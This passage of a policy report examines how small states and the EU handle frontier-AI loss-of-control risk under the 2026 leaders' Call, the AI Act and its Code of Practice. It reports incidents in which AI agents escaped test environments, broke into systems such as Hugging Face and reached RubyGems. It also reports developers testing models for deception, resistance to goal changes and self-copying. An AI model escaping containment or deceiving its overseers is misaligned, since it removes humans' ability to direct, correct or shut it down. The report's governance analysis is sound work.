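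The comparison describes the bargain well. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections in return for help with peaceful uses. The Call similarly combines oversight with wider access to expertise and a promise not to widen the gap in how much different countries benefit from AI. That makes it more attractive to Kenya or Moldova than a plan that only imposes restrictions.

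The comparison with nuclear control works less well for inspection. IAEA inspectors can weigh plutonium, seal containers and check what they find against a country's records. An AI model is a file that someone can copy in hours, and its dangerous abilities can be found only by testing, which may miss them. The chips that train models are a closer equivalent of uranium, because they are physical, expensive and concentrated in a few large data centres. Inspectors could count the chips, but they could not tell from the count what was being trained on them.

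The nuclear system also places most of its checks on the wrong countries for this purpose. Countries without nuclear weapons have to declare all their nuclear material, while the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency designed the same way would inspect Norway and Finland thoroughly and leave out the laboratories in California and China that build frontier models. To be useful, it would have to inspect the strongest states' companies most closely.

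The IAEA took almost four years to set up, even with the support of both superpowers. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, and the Soviet Union was a founding member when it started work in 1957. Støre has no such support, and he conceded that progress depends heavily on what China and the United States do. But he saw deep unease in both countries about AI's destructive potential, which might eventually lead them to negotiate.

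When NTB asked who would take the proposal forward, Støre said he would not decide yet between the UN and something more regional. He pointed to work in the G7 under French leadership and noted that a G7 agreement would include the United States.

### The American rejection and other objections

On 22 September, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). His administration preferred a White House accord, signed that month by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, in which the companies promised voluntary safety measures with no formal enforcement. American and Chinese officials had met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety, The Straits Times reported. An agreement between the two countries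 would probably do more than the Call to change how developers behave, but small states would have no part in writing it.

NTB asked Støre what chance he had when leaders like Trump oppose more regulation. He answered that such problems are never easy, but that one can't start by giving up.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Norwegian academics. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, said that the Call had no real power and that Støre's signature does not govern what an American company develops, as Eriksen reported in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (2026). He did not rule out that such appeals could help in the long run, but he wanted Europe to innovate more as well as regulate. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, pointed out that the Call involved no treaty, obligation or possibility of sanctions, and described it as a promise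 to want to make rules.

Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, more or less accepted this when NRK asked him what a call changes. He defended the call by saying that a few companies in a few countries lead the research, so Norway has little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it has. This fairly describes a small state's position and explains why Norway would try diplomacy, but it does not show that diplomacy will work.

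Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, had a different complaint. He argued that the real problem is that society is losing control of the companies that make the technology. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the companies carried on. The EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European legislation and the laws against computer hacking, and by making developers liable. Cash.ch quotes him as arguing that the recklessness would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

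Støre and Stubb do not seem to have replied to him directly. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, gave his argument some support in October when she said the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. If she is right, the Act's effect will depend on how firmly the Commission uses it.

Spielkamp is right about the timing, but he may be too confident about hacking laws, which generally apply only if somebody intended the intrusion. Enforcement in Brussels would help Estonia, but it would do less about a model that a company trains in the United States and never releases in Europe. A government can both negotiate at the UN and enforce the AI Act, because the diplomats who negotiate are not the officials who investigate companies.

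### What had followed by early December

Guterres welcomed the Call and encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to work with the UN scientific panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Støre and Stubb hosted the virtual meeting on 28 October that led to Singapore's proposal for an incident-reporting pilot.

The G7 route that Støre had mentioned did not produce an agreement with Washington in 2026, but France organised a related declaration. The leaders of Norway, Finland, France, Canada, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it in Paris on 9 November, together with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face and several smaller companies, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). Google, Meta, xAI and the American government were not among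 the first signatories. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories name the September Call as part of the groundwork for their declaration.

The Paris signatories committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, accepting principles of responsibility and accountability, and sharing more information, including early warnings of "serious cyber and AI control incidents". They also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that outsiders can compare models from different companies, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*.

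This is more concrete than the September text, and developers have signed on to it, but it is less binding because they joined voluntarily and can leave. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow up.

Three days later Norway signed a statement of intent with the United Kingdom. The UK had stayed out of the September Call, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hoped to broker his own global agreement through the G20. The two governments want the British AI safety institute and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway, to share testing and evaluation methods and knowledge about the risks of advanced AI. The UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations, and everything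 in it depends on available resources. But it is Norway's most practical result so far, because the British institute has the experience with frontier models that Norway lacks.

On 23 November Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risk with independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). That gives the Call's supporters a rough deadline. In early December their proposed institution was still only an idea.

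### Norway's policy at home

In September 2024, two years before the Call, Støre told a seminar in Oslo that he wanted 80 per cent of the public sector to have adopted AI by the end of 2025, and gave the health service as an example (Støre, *Opening address by the Prime Minister at the Cutting Edge AI seminar*, 2024). Later that month his government launched a digitalisation strategy for 2024 to 2030.

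Some members of Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, raised loss of control in domestic politics, though the government did not. In a committee report from the 2024–25 session, they warned that AI can act on its own and that misuse, accidents and loss of control therefore pose a major risk. They also worried about concentrated power and manipulated elections. Their main complaint was that the government had talked about cooperation when it launched its strategy, then failed to invite civil society organisations into the expert groups that shaped digital policy.

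Norway's Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance is in charge of AI policy. In March 2025 it announced AI Norway, a national arena for "innovative and responsible use of AI", in *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025). The ministry was then preparing to bring the EU's AI Act into Norwegian law. Norway is outside the EU but adopts much of its legislation. Twenty months later, AI Norway was supposed to exchange knowledge about dangerous capabilities with one of the best safety institutes in the world. That is a rather different job, and the British statement provides no extra staff or money for it.

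Emergency planning is the job of a different ministry, justice, whose civil protection directorate analyses severe crises for the whole country. Micaelsen's ministry could therefore know a great deal about frontier models without anyone having planned what Norway would do if one got out of control. Støre has said that the authorities have a special responsibility for the digital security of vital services. The natural next step would be for him to tell the two ministries which of them must prepare for a loss of control.

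### Finland, Denmark, Iceland and Latvia

A leader's signature on a foreign policy statement may not commit the ministries that run AI policy at home, depending partly on who signed.

| Country | Who signed the Call | Signed in Paris on 9 November | First national AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Prime minister | Yes | 2020 |
| Finland | President and prime minister | Yes | 2017 |
| Denmark | Prime minister | No | 2019 |
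| Iceland | Prime minister | No | 2021 |
| Estonia | Prime minister | No | 2019 |
| Latvia | President | No | 2020 |

Finland's president leads foreign policy together with the government but has little say over domestic matters. Stubb can campaign for an international institution, but he cannot rewrite Finland's AI strategy or order the interior ministry to add an entry on AI to the national risk assessment it coordinates. The signature of the prime minister, Petteri Orpo, therefore matters more for domestic policy. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, has a mainly representative role, and no member of the Latvian government signed with him at the launch, so his signature is the weakest evidence of the six that ministries will act.

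All six countries wrote their first strategies before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when few officials anywhere were thinking about AI agents that break into computers. Some have since added newer plans, and an assessor should read those. In February 2025, well before the Call, the *Global Index for AI Safety* gave Norway, Finland and Denmark a zero for planning against existential risk.

The Call matters most to an assessor in Denmark, who previously had little to cite except the EU's signature at Bletchley. The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, has now signed a text stating that AI must remain under human control. Her signature does not settle which Danish minister is responsible for this, or whether the national risk assessment considers what would happen if human control failed, but an assessor can now ask. The same questions apply in Iceland and Latvia.

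### Estonia

Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, has gone further than most countries in putting AI into schools. In February 2025 it announced AI Leap, a programme named after the Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet into Estonian classrooms in the 1990s. AI Leap was to give about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades free access to AI tools from September 2025 and train their teachers, and OpenAI agreed to supply a version of ChatGPT. Prime Minister Kristen Michal signed the Call a year after the programme was due to start.

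It would be unfair to call this hypocrisy, because a country can reasonably want its pupils to understand a technology that it also wants regulated. The leaders were concerned about agents that can act on other computer systems, and a chatbot that helps a sixteen-year-old with chemistry has very little opportunity to escape human control.

The programme matters more for the danger that people gradually get out of practice at doing things themselves. The Call's Norwegian and Estonian signatories differ most on this point. Støre told his party in September that schools should mostly do without AI, although children should learn to understand it, and he warned against letting it do their thinking. Estonia expects pupils to use AI anyway and wants them to learn to use it well with a teacher. It is too early to tell who is right, and Estonia would gain valuable evidence by regularly testing what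 its pupils can still do unaided.

Estonia's government is exposed because it already does so much online. More than half of the votes in the 2023 parliamentary election were cast over the internet. An AI system that disrupted the country's networks would do more damage there than in a state that still relies on paper. But the government probably uses less AI than its reputation suggests, judging by the National Audit Office's check of the official list of AI systems.

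The quality of that list would matter in an emergency. If a developer announced one evening that a model was unsafe and had to be withdrawn, officials would need to know by morning which hospitals, courts and tax offices depended on it. A list that specialists don't trust would not help them much. Correcting the list is cheap, and a corrected list would also help during ordinary failures.

Estonia's digital defences give it an advantage that is not apparent from its AI policy alone. It has taken digital defence seriously since 2007, when a wave of cyberattacks hit its banks, newspapers and ministries. It keeps copies of its most important state records in a data centre in Luxembourg so that the government could carry on if it lost its systems at home. Estonia made these preparations with a hostile state in mind, but they would also help if an AI agent damaged the originals. They would be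 of little use if AI systems had escaped human control everywhere, including in Luxembourg.

Estonia also has a little leverage that most signatories lack, because OpenAI likes to present it as a model customer. Without waiting for the UN, Estonia could make prompt warning of any incident that affects its systems a condition of its next school contract.

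## Ireland, Luxembourg and Malta: small states under the EU's rules for frontier models

Estonia can put conditions in its contracts with OpenAI, but no EU government supervises the company's models. The European Commission has had the power to do that since August 2026, under the EU's AI Act. Ireland (about 5.5 million people), Luxembourg (just under 700,000) and Malta (under 600,000) therefore don't have to check whether frontier developers test their models and reduce the risks, which was the job they were least able to do themselves. They still have to deal with their own emergencies. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Commission can act on models that companies have not released.

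### Which models the EU supervises

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their most advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. A model falls into this group, unless its developer can show that it shouldn't, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). A common rule of thumb gives the number for a language model:

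training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will.

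Because developers keep learning to train capable models with less computing power, the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, based on its abilities or number of users.

Developers outside Europe have the same duties, because the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This includes a Californian or Chinese company that sells access to its model in Malta.

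The AI Act has covered loss of control from the start. Its preamble mentions unintended problems of control over models whose behaviour departs from human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the large-scale harms that developers must address, alongside chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Human extinction is not a separate category, but most of the ways researchers fear it could happen involve one of these risks.

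### What developers have to do

Developers of these models have four main duties. They must evaluate the models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce their systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the models and the hardware they run on against attack.

The details are in a Code of Practice from July 2025, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, governments and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, because a developer may show that it complies with the Act in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Meta refused. Signatories must examine their most capable models for four risks, including loss of control, which the Code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

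A signatory works out how a loss of control could happen, then tests the model for relevant abilities and tendencies, such as deceiving people or resisting changes to its goals. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be and compares the result with risk levels it defined in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, it has to add safeguards or keep the model off the market. It reports all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and generally has to let independent evaluators test the model too.

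The main weakness is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable, although the AI Office can challenge its reasoning. Two companies could follow the same steps and reach opposite decisions if only one of them thinks a one per cent chance of disaster is tolerable.

The Code also gives developers two days to make a first report if their model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying itself out of the company's control. Australia waited three months to hear about the break-in at its health database. Reports under the Code would arrive much sooner, provided that companies notice the incidents and accept that the rules apply.

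Signatories must also assign responsibility for systemic risk inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people given these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A government could do the same, since its ministries may be less clear than OpenAI about who is responsible for a loss of control over AI.

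### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them and require companies to reduce risks. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn.

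The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set on safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, on copyright and training data. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's break-ins, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

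On 6 November the AI Office asked both companies for more information. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that companies were sending incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This is a serious problem for any system that relies on reporting, because a two-day deadline doesn't help if the developer only learns of an incident two months later.

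In May, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI should have reported this under the AI Act and did not, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. By mid-October, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission had not established a breach of the Act over the summer's incidents or imposed a penalty. The AI Office had held its powers for only ten weeks by then, so this is weak evidence about how strict it will be.

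### How the scientific panel can raise an alarm

The AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, that the Commission appointed in June 2026. The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the Commission has missed a model that belongs in the systemic-risk group. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires an alert to include the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the developer.

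The European Union's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of members to support an alert, which is 31 people if all 60 seats are filled. The threshold protects developers from one alarmist scientist, but reaching it could be slow in an emergency, given how far experts disagree about loss of control. After an alert, the Commission may, but need not, open an assessment once it has informed the AI Board, on which each member state has one representative.

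The panel began by contributing questions to the latest requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. On 23 November its members discussed the scope of their first projects, one of which concerns loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

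A small state can't issue an alert, but its market surveillance authority may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when the authority needs this for its own work. The state can also call on the panel's experts for help with enforcement, which lets Malta consult specialists it could not employ itself.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which mainly gives companies more time to comply. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. As the National Law Review points out, it did not delay the rules for frontier models.

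The Omnibus moved more supervision to Brussels. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. ChatGPT is one such system, but the Irish authorities still supervise an assistant that an Irish bank builds on another company's model. For the systems under its sole control, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises and interview people, Mondaq adds, and some of those premises will be in Dublin.

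Small member states had a chance to influence the change. Ireland and Malta were among 21 governments that sent drafting suggestions or comments on a compromise text, which are collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says in its preamble that it was needed partly because of delays in setting up national supervision. The delays show that an EU law can assign a country a task it is not ready for, which is a reason to be careful about giving national authorities more to do.

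### Models in testing and internal use

The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The most alarming incidents of 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in, happened at this stage, which the Act covers least clearly.

The Commission's statements on this are hard to reconcile. It told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reproduces a narrower answer that a Commission official gave in October. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they will apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, which the official thought had happened with Hugging Face.

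Perhaps both are right about different models. If a company releases a model in the EU, it may have to account for everything since the start of training. If it abandons a prototype or keeps it for its own researchers, the duties may not apply because the model was never placed on the market. Under the preamble, internal use also generally falls outside the rules unless it is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights in the EU. An escaped agent that stole Irish patients' records would affect their rights, but a duty to assess the risk that began only then would come too late to prevent the theft.

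Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply before release, because the Act is product legislation. Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for the European Parliament, believes the Commission has the powers and mainly needs money, expertise and political support to use them. The courts may eventually have to decide.

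The remedies were also designed for products. Taking a model off the European market puts pressure on the developer but does not stop an agent running on a server in Texas. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, told Soares that a company can reply that it has shut the model down and is now using another. He suggested that regulators clarify what they can demand in advance, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. Such limits would address the summer's incidents much more directly than a recall.

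The EU's rules are harder to enforce for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The rules cover developers who release a sufficiently powerful one in the EU, but a company with no staff, customers or assets in Europe may ignore a fine, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### What is left to a member state

The division of work after the Omnibus is roughly as follows.

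| Task | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| Checking that developers evaluate frontier models and reduce their risks | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Supervising products that a developer builds on its own model | AI Office |
| Supervising most other AI systems | National authorities |
| Ranking AI against other threats to the country | National government |
| Keeping hospitals, power and payments running in an emergency | National government |
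| Military and national security uses | National government, outside the AI Act |

EU civil protection law requires member states to assess their disaster risks and send the Commission a summary every three years. The next summary is due at the end of December 2026. The law does not require a government to include loss of control over AI in its assessment.

In 2021, criminals encrypted computers belonging to Ireland's health service, the HSE, which switched off all its IT systems to contain the damage. Hospitals cancelled appointments, staff went back to pen and paper, and full recovery took about four months. A review commissioned by the HSE found that no single senior manager had been responsible for cybersecurity. EU officials in Brussels could not have told individual Irish hospitals which machines to disconnect. People carried out this attack, but an AI agent could do similar damage.

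If the Commission ordered a dangerous model off the market, every public body that relied on it would need a substitute, possibly within days. This is another reason for governments to keep an accurate list of the AI their public bodies use, as Estonia also needs to do.

Liability is also partly national. An EU directive on defective products covers software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into their own law. Gori notes that the directive lets a manufacturer argue that a product left the manufacturer's control against the manufacturer's will. Irish or Maltese judges might be among the first to decide whether this defence works for an escaped AI agent, or whether the court should look at what the company had done to contain it, both of which are unclear.

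Member states also share in decisions made in Brussels, but larger populations carry more weight in the Council, where ministers vote on laws. A law normally needs the support of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Ireland, Luxembourg and Malta make up 11 per cent of the states but about 1.5 per cent of the population. On the AI Board, though, Malta has as many representatives as Germany. Governments can also lend officials to the Commission, which is probably the cheapest way for a small country to get people with experience of frontier models, as long as they return afterwards.

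### Ireland

Ireland published its AI strategy, *AI – Here for Good*, in 2021 and refreshed it in November 2024 to take account of generative AI and the AI Act. The strategy is largely about trustworthy use, skills, research, and AI adoption by businesses and public services. The *Global Index for AI Safety* gives Ireland zero for planning, but that score doesn't reflect Ireland's part in making EU law, a role New Zealand doesn't have.

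An Irish policy on extreme risks would most obviously belong in the National Risk Assessment, an overview of strategic risks that the Taoiseach's (prime minister's) department publishes. It has long covered disruptive technology. The defence department's Office of Emergency Planning coordinates a separate assessment of emergencies. Loss of control over AI belongs in both, and an entry on jobs or disinformation would not be enough. The government could use the first assessment to explain why the risk matters to Ireland and the second to set out who would act.

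The Irish government also set up an AI Advisory Council of independent experts in January 2024, and in 2025 the council proposed a national observatory to track AI's effects. Parliament has had a joint committee on AI since 2025. The committee can question ministers in public, which makes it a good place to ask who would take charge if the AI Office warned Ireland that a model had escaped human control.

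The Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, signed the September 2026 Call (NewsIreland.EU, *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands*, 2026). Together with the Bletchley Declaration, this gives an assessor two statements by the government itself. The Call is also evidence that Martin does not think EU law is enough, since he asked for an international institution as well. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, also signed, days after a Commission spokesperson had said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. These positions are compatible if the spokesperson meant the European market and the signatories were thinking about the rest of the world.

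Unusually many technology companies run their European business from Dublin, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Irish regulator is the lead authority for many of them under EU data protection law. It has used this position to limit the data used to train AI. In 2024, at the regulator's request, Meta paused plans to train its models on Europeans' posts. The same year, X agreed to stop using some data to train its chatbot Grok after the regulator took it to court.

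The AI Act gives Ireland no such role for frontier models, because the Commission alone supervises their developers. This is probably for the best, since Ireland depends heavily on these companies for jobs and corporation tax, and critics spent years accusing its data regulator of being too slow with them. Irish officials may not be the first to hear about an incident, even if the company has an office nearby, because developers report to the AI Office, and to national authorities only "as appropriate".

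Ireland has had more influence than usual in the second half of 2026, because it holds the rotating presidency of the Council and its ministers chair most of the meetings. Virkkunen announced at an AI summit in Dublin on 14 October that enforcement had begun. The presidency passes to Lithuania in January.

### Luxembourg and Malta

Luxembourg published its first AI vision in 2019 and a new strategy in May 2025, together with strategies for data and quantum technology. The main theme is digital sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. The government is investing in computing power, skills and AI for business. Luxembourg hosts the headquarters of the EU's joint supercomputing programme and Amazon's European head office. Sovereignty helps if a foreign supplier cuts off access or fails, but it does less for safety, since a model can misbehave wherever it runs.

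Luxembourg is better placed to handle emergencies than its size suggests. Its High Commission for National Protection, which answers to the prime minister, coordinates crisis planning across government. In July 2025 a cyberattack brought down much of the country's telephone and mobile network for several hours, and some people could not reach the emergency services. The High Commission could run an exercise in which the attacker is an AI agent and nobody knows who, if anyone, is directing it.

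Malta's 2019 strategy aims to make the country "the ultimate AI launchpad". It covers investment, adoption in the public and private sectors, and supporting work on education, law and infrastructure. It also proposed a national certification scheme for AI systems, to be run by the Malta Digital Innovation Authority. The scheme gave Malta some experience with testing well before most small countries, although certifying a company's product is much easier than finding out whether a frontier model hides its capabilities.

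The President of the Republic of Finland's website does not list Luxembourg or Malta among the Call's original signatories, and neither country signed at Bletchley. An assessor should check whether they were among the nine countries that joined the Call later. If not, the AI Act is a better standard to hold them to, because it binds both governments and treats loss of control as a systemic risk.

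### Whether a small member can leave the subject to Brussels

There is a good case for leaving frontier models to the EU. If Luxembourg demanded access to a model on its own, it would fail, but the Commission represents a market of about 450 million people. Separate tests by 27 governments would also waste the time of scarce experts. If a national strategy says in one paragraph that the AI Office supervises frontier models and explains how the country works with it, an assessor should accept that as an answer on supervision.

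Relying on the EU prepares a small state poorly for emergencies, because the EU offers coordination and help but leaves the decisions to national governments. Prevention is also incomplete while the Commission's powers over unreleased models are in dispute. A small member state can't resolve that dispute alone, but it can ask for clearer rules through the AI Board and the Council, which takes a few days of an official's time.

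The cheapest step for all three governments is to set up a contact point that answers at any hour, which New Zealand could also do. Unlike New Zealand, they would need to give the number to the AI Office as well as to developers.

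## Small developing countries: the AI Playbook for Small States and early national strategies

Malta can leave the supervision of frontier developers to the European Commission. Mauritius, with about 1.3 million people, has no comparable body to rely on and far fewer specialists than Singapore or Norway. Small developing countries have still begun to write AI policies, usually with help from UN agencies. These mostly cover using AI in health care, farming, schools and public services. Rwanda's policy and Mauritius's strategy don't mention existential risk, and neither does the AI Playbook for Small States, which Singapore and Rwanda compiled in 2024.

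### What the Playbook advises

Before writing that guide, IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), Singapore asked the members of the Forum of Small States what made AI difficult for them. They named four problems: too little money, too little data, too few experts, and home markets too small to give them economies of scale or much say abroad. Twenty-four governments besides Singapore's and Rwanda's gave comments or material, from Denmark and Switzerland to Lesotho, Fiji and Timor-Leste. So did UNDP and the UN's telecommunications agency. (Rwanda now has about 14 million people, which puts it over the usual cutoff for a small state, but it works with the Forum.)

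Most of the advice is about how governments can promote AI adoption by training people, arranging access to computing power and data, picking a few priority industries and trying AI out in public services. For example, Mauritius uses drones to monitor its sugar cane, and in Rwanda, which has about one doctor per 10,000 patients, a chatbot helps call-centre nurses work out who needs urgent care.

The chapter on trust, one of four, covers risks inherent in a model, such as made-up answers and bias, and risks from how people use it, such as misinformation and cyberattacks. IMDA recommends a broad governance framework, free testing tools and, at first, reliance on existing laws. No passage covers existential or catastrophic risk, loss of control or frontier models. The closest is the phrase "safety and alignment R&D", which appears without explanation in a list of the nine parts of Singapore's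 framework for generative AI.

The AI Playbook for Small States probably leaves out existential risk because it was built around what members had asked for. Singapore, which helped compile it, knew about the subject and had mentioned it in its own strategy nine months earlier. Building a guide around requests is reasonable, but a ministry with three people working on AI will ask about the problems it already has rather than future risks.

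IMDA intends to update the Playbook. Singapore's message has changed since 2024. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, warned the UN General Assembly about autonomous systems escaping human control and rogue actors developing biological weapons, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Singapore at UN warns AI outpacing safeguards amid global risks* (2026). Singapore could include the same warning in the next edition, along with a response that a team of three officials could carry out.

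### Rwanda

In *The National AI Policy* (2023), Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation set out to make the country "Africa's AI Lab and Responsible AI Champion". Five of the policy's six priority areas are about skills, infrastructure, data and adoption by government and business. The sixth, the only one the ministry labels a safeguard, is a set of ethical guidelines. It accounts for seven of the roughly 75 activities in the implementation plan, including publicising the guidelines and holding a yearly forum to discuss them. The ministry acknowledges "significant risks" with many applications of AI but does not mention catastrophe or loss of control.

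Growth is a large part of AI's appeal to Rwanda's government, which wants AI to contribute up to 6 per cent of GDP, according to the International Science Council (2026). The AI policy was expected to need $76.5 million over five years, or about a dollar per Rwandan per year, the New Times reported in *Rwanda Seeks U.S.$76 Million for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023), carried by allAfrica. That figure was a cost estimate, not funding already secured. The catastrophic-risk unit that Boyd and Wilson proposed for New Zealand would have cost roughly as much in its first year as Rwanda's entire AI policy in an average year, so it would not be sensible to recommend that Rwanda copy it.

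Rwanda's more immediate problem is working out which body does what. The plan gives lead roles to more than a dozen bodies and proposes a Responsible AI Office inside the ministry to coordinate them. The office would carry out the policy, monitor progress, handle communications and represent Rwanda abroad, but its listed tasks do not include responding to incidents.

Three years later, UNDP's work with Rwanda on trust and safety showed a need for clearer coordination "around AI risk and escalation", according to UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* (2026). Escalation here means passing a problem to someone with the authority to deal with it. If a nurse notices that a triage chatbot has started giving dangerous advice, she needs to know whom to call, and that person needs to know who can switch it off. UNDP did not have a global loss of control in mind, but the same chain of calls would work if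 a foreign developer withdrew an unsafe model, and it costs very little to set up.

UNDP (2026) still cites the 2023 policy in its latest assessment of Rwanda's AI potential, so the gap matters now. Assessors may have more influence in Rwanda than in most countries because the ministry chose the country's rank in a well-known AI readiness index as one of its measures of success. If such an index gave credit for an AI emergency procedure, Rwanda would have an incentive to write one.

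### Mauritius

Mauritius's *National AI Strategy 2025-2030* aims to make the country a trusted regional leader in responsible AI by 2029 and to make AI a new pillar of the economy. The government launched it on 9 April 2026 with technical support from UNDP (UNDP, 2026). Officials aligned the strategy with the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's readiness framework, neither of which would have prompted them to consider catastrophic risk.

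Officials want citizens to recognise four risks: bias, misinformation, exclusion and misuse of data. They also want public courses to correct "misconceptions and fears surrounding AI", partly by highlighting its benefits. This is close to New Zealand's complaint about dystopian media coverage, and it looks worse now because some of the fears proved well founded in the break-ins of mid-2026.

The passage closest to addressing loss of control is the ethical principle "Ensure AI systems remain under human control". The leaders who signed the September 2026 Call used almost the same words five months later. In the Mauritian document, the principle appears beside an instruction to define who is responsible for decisions and outcomes, and it reads as guidance for organisations that have chosen to use an AI system. It includes no plan for a system that no one can stop and that Mauritius did not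 choose to use.

A short entry in a table of responsibilities is more useful. It assigns the national computer emergency team to develop "AI-aware incident playbooks" and run exercises in different sectors. Both are on the World Internet Conference's 2026 checklist, and Mauritius planned them before the summer's break-ins. One exercise could simulate a foreign AI agent inside a hospital network, with no ransom demand and nobody to negotiate with. It would cost little more than an exercise about an ordinary hacker.

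The strategy comes with the ministry's *FAIR Guidelines for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which officials wrote for an economy with "limited administrative capacity". The guidelines apply to any system, foreign or local, whose use affects people in Mauritius, which would include an OpenAI agent that breaks into a Mauritian database. But they are not binding, and they exclude military and national security uses. They advise organisations to adjust, limit or withdraw a system whose risks become unacceptable, but only the organisation running the system can do this.

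Mauritius is also about to become more dependent on AI. The government plans to make a digital assistant called DIVA, the "24/7 companion of every Mauritian", the default way for citizens to deal with the state on their phones. It is buying the official system separately, but the working prototype described on the Mauritius AI Unit's *Public AI Documents* page runs on a model from Anthropic, so an order like the American one of July 2026 could cut off the prototype's access to that model. Whichever model DIVA uses, the government will need another way to provide the same services if the model becomes unavailable or unsafe. For the most urgent services, a telephone line and trained clerks would be enough.

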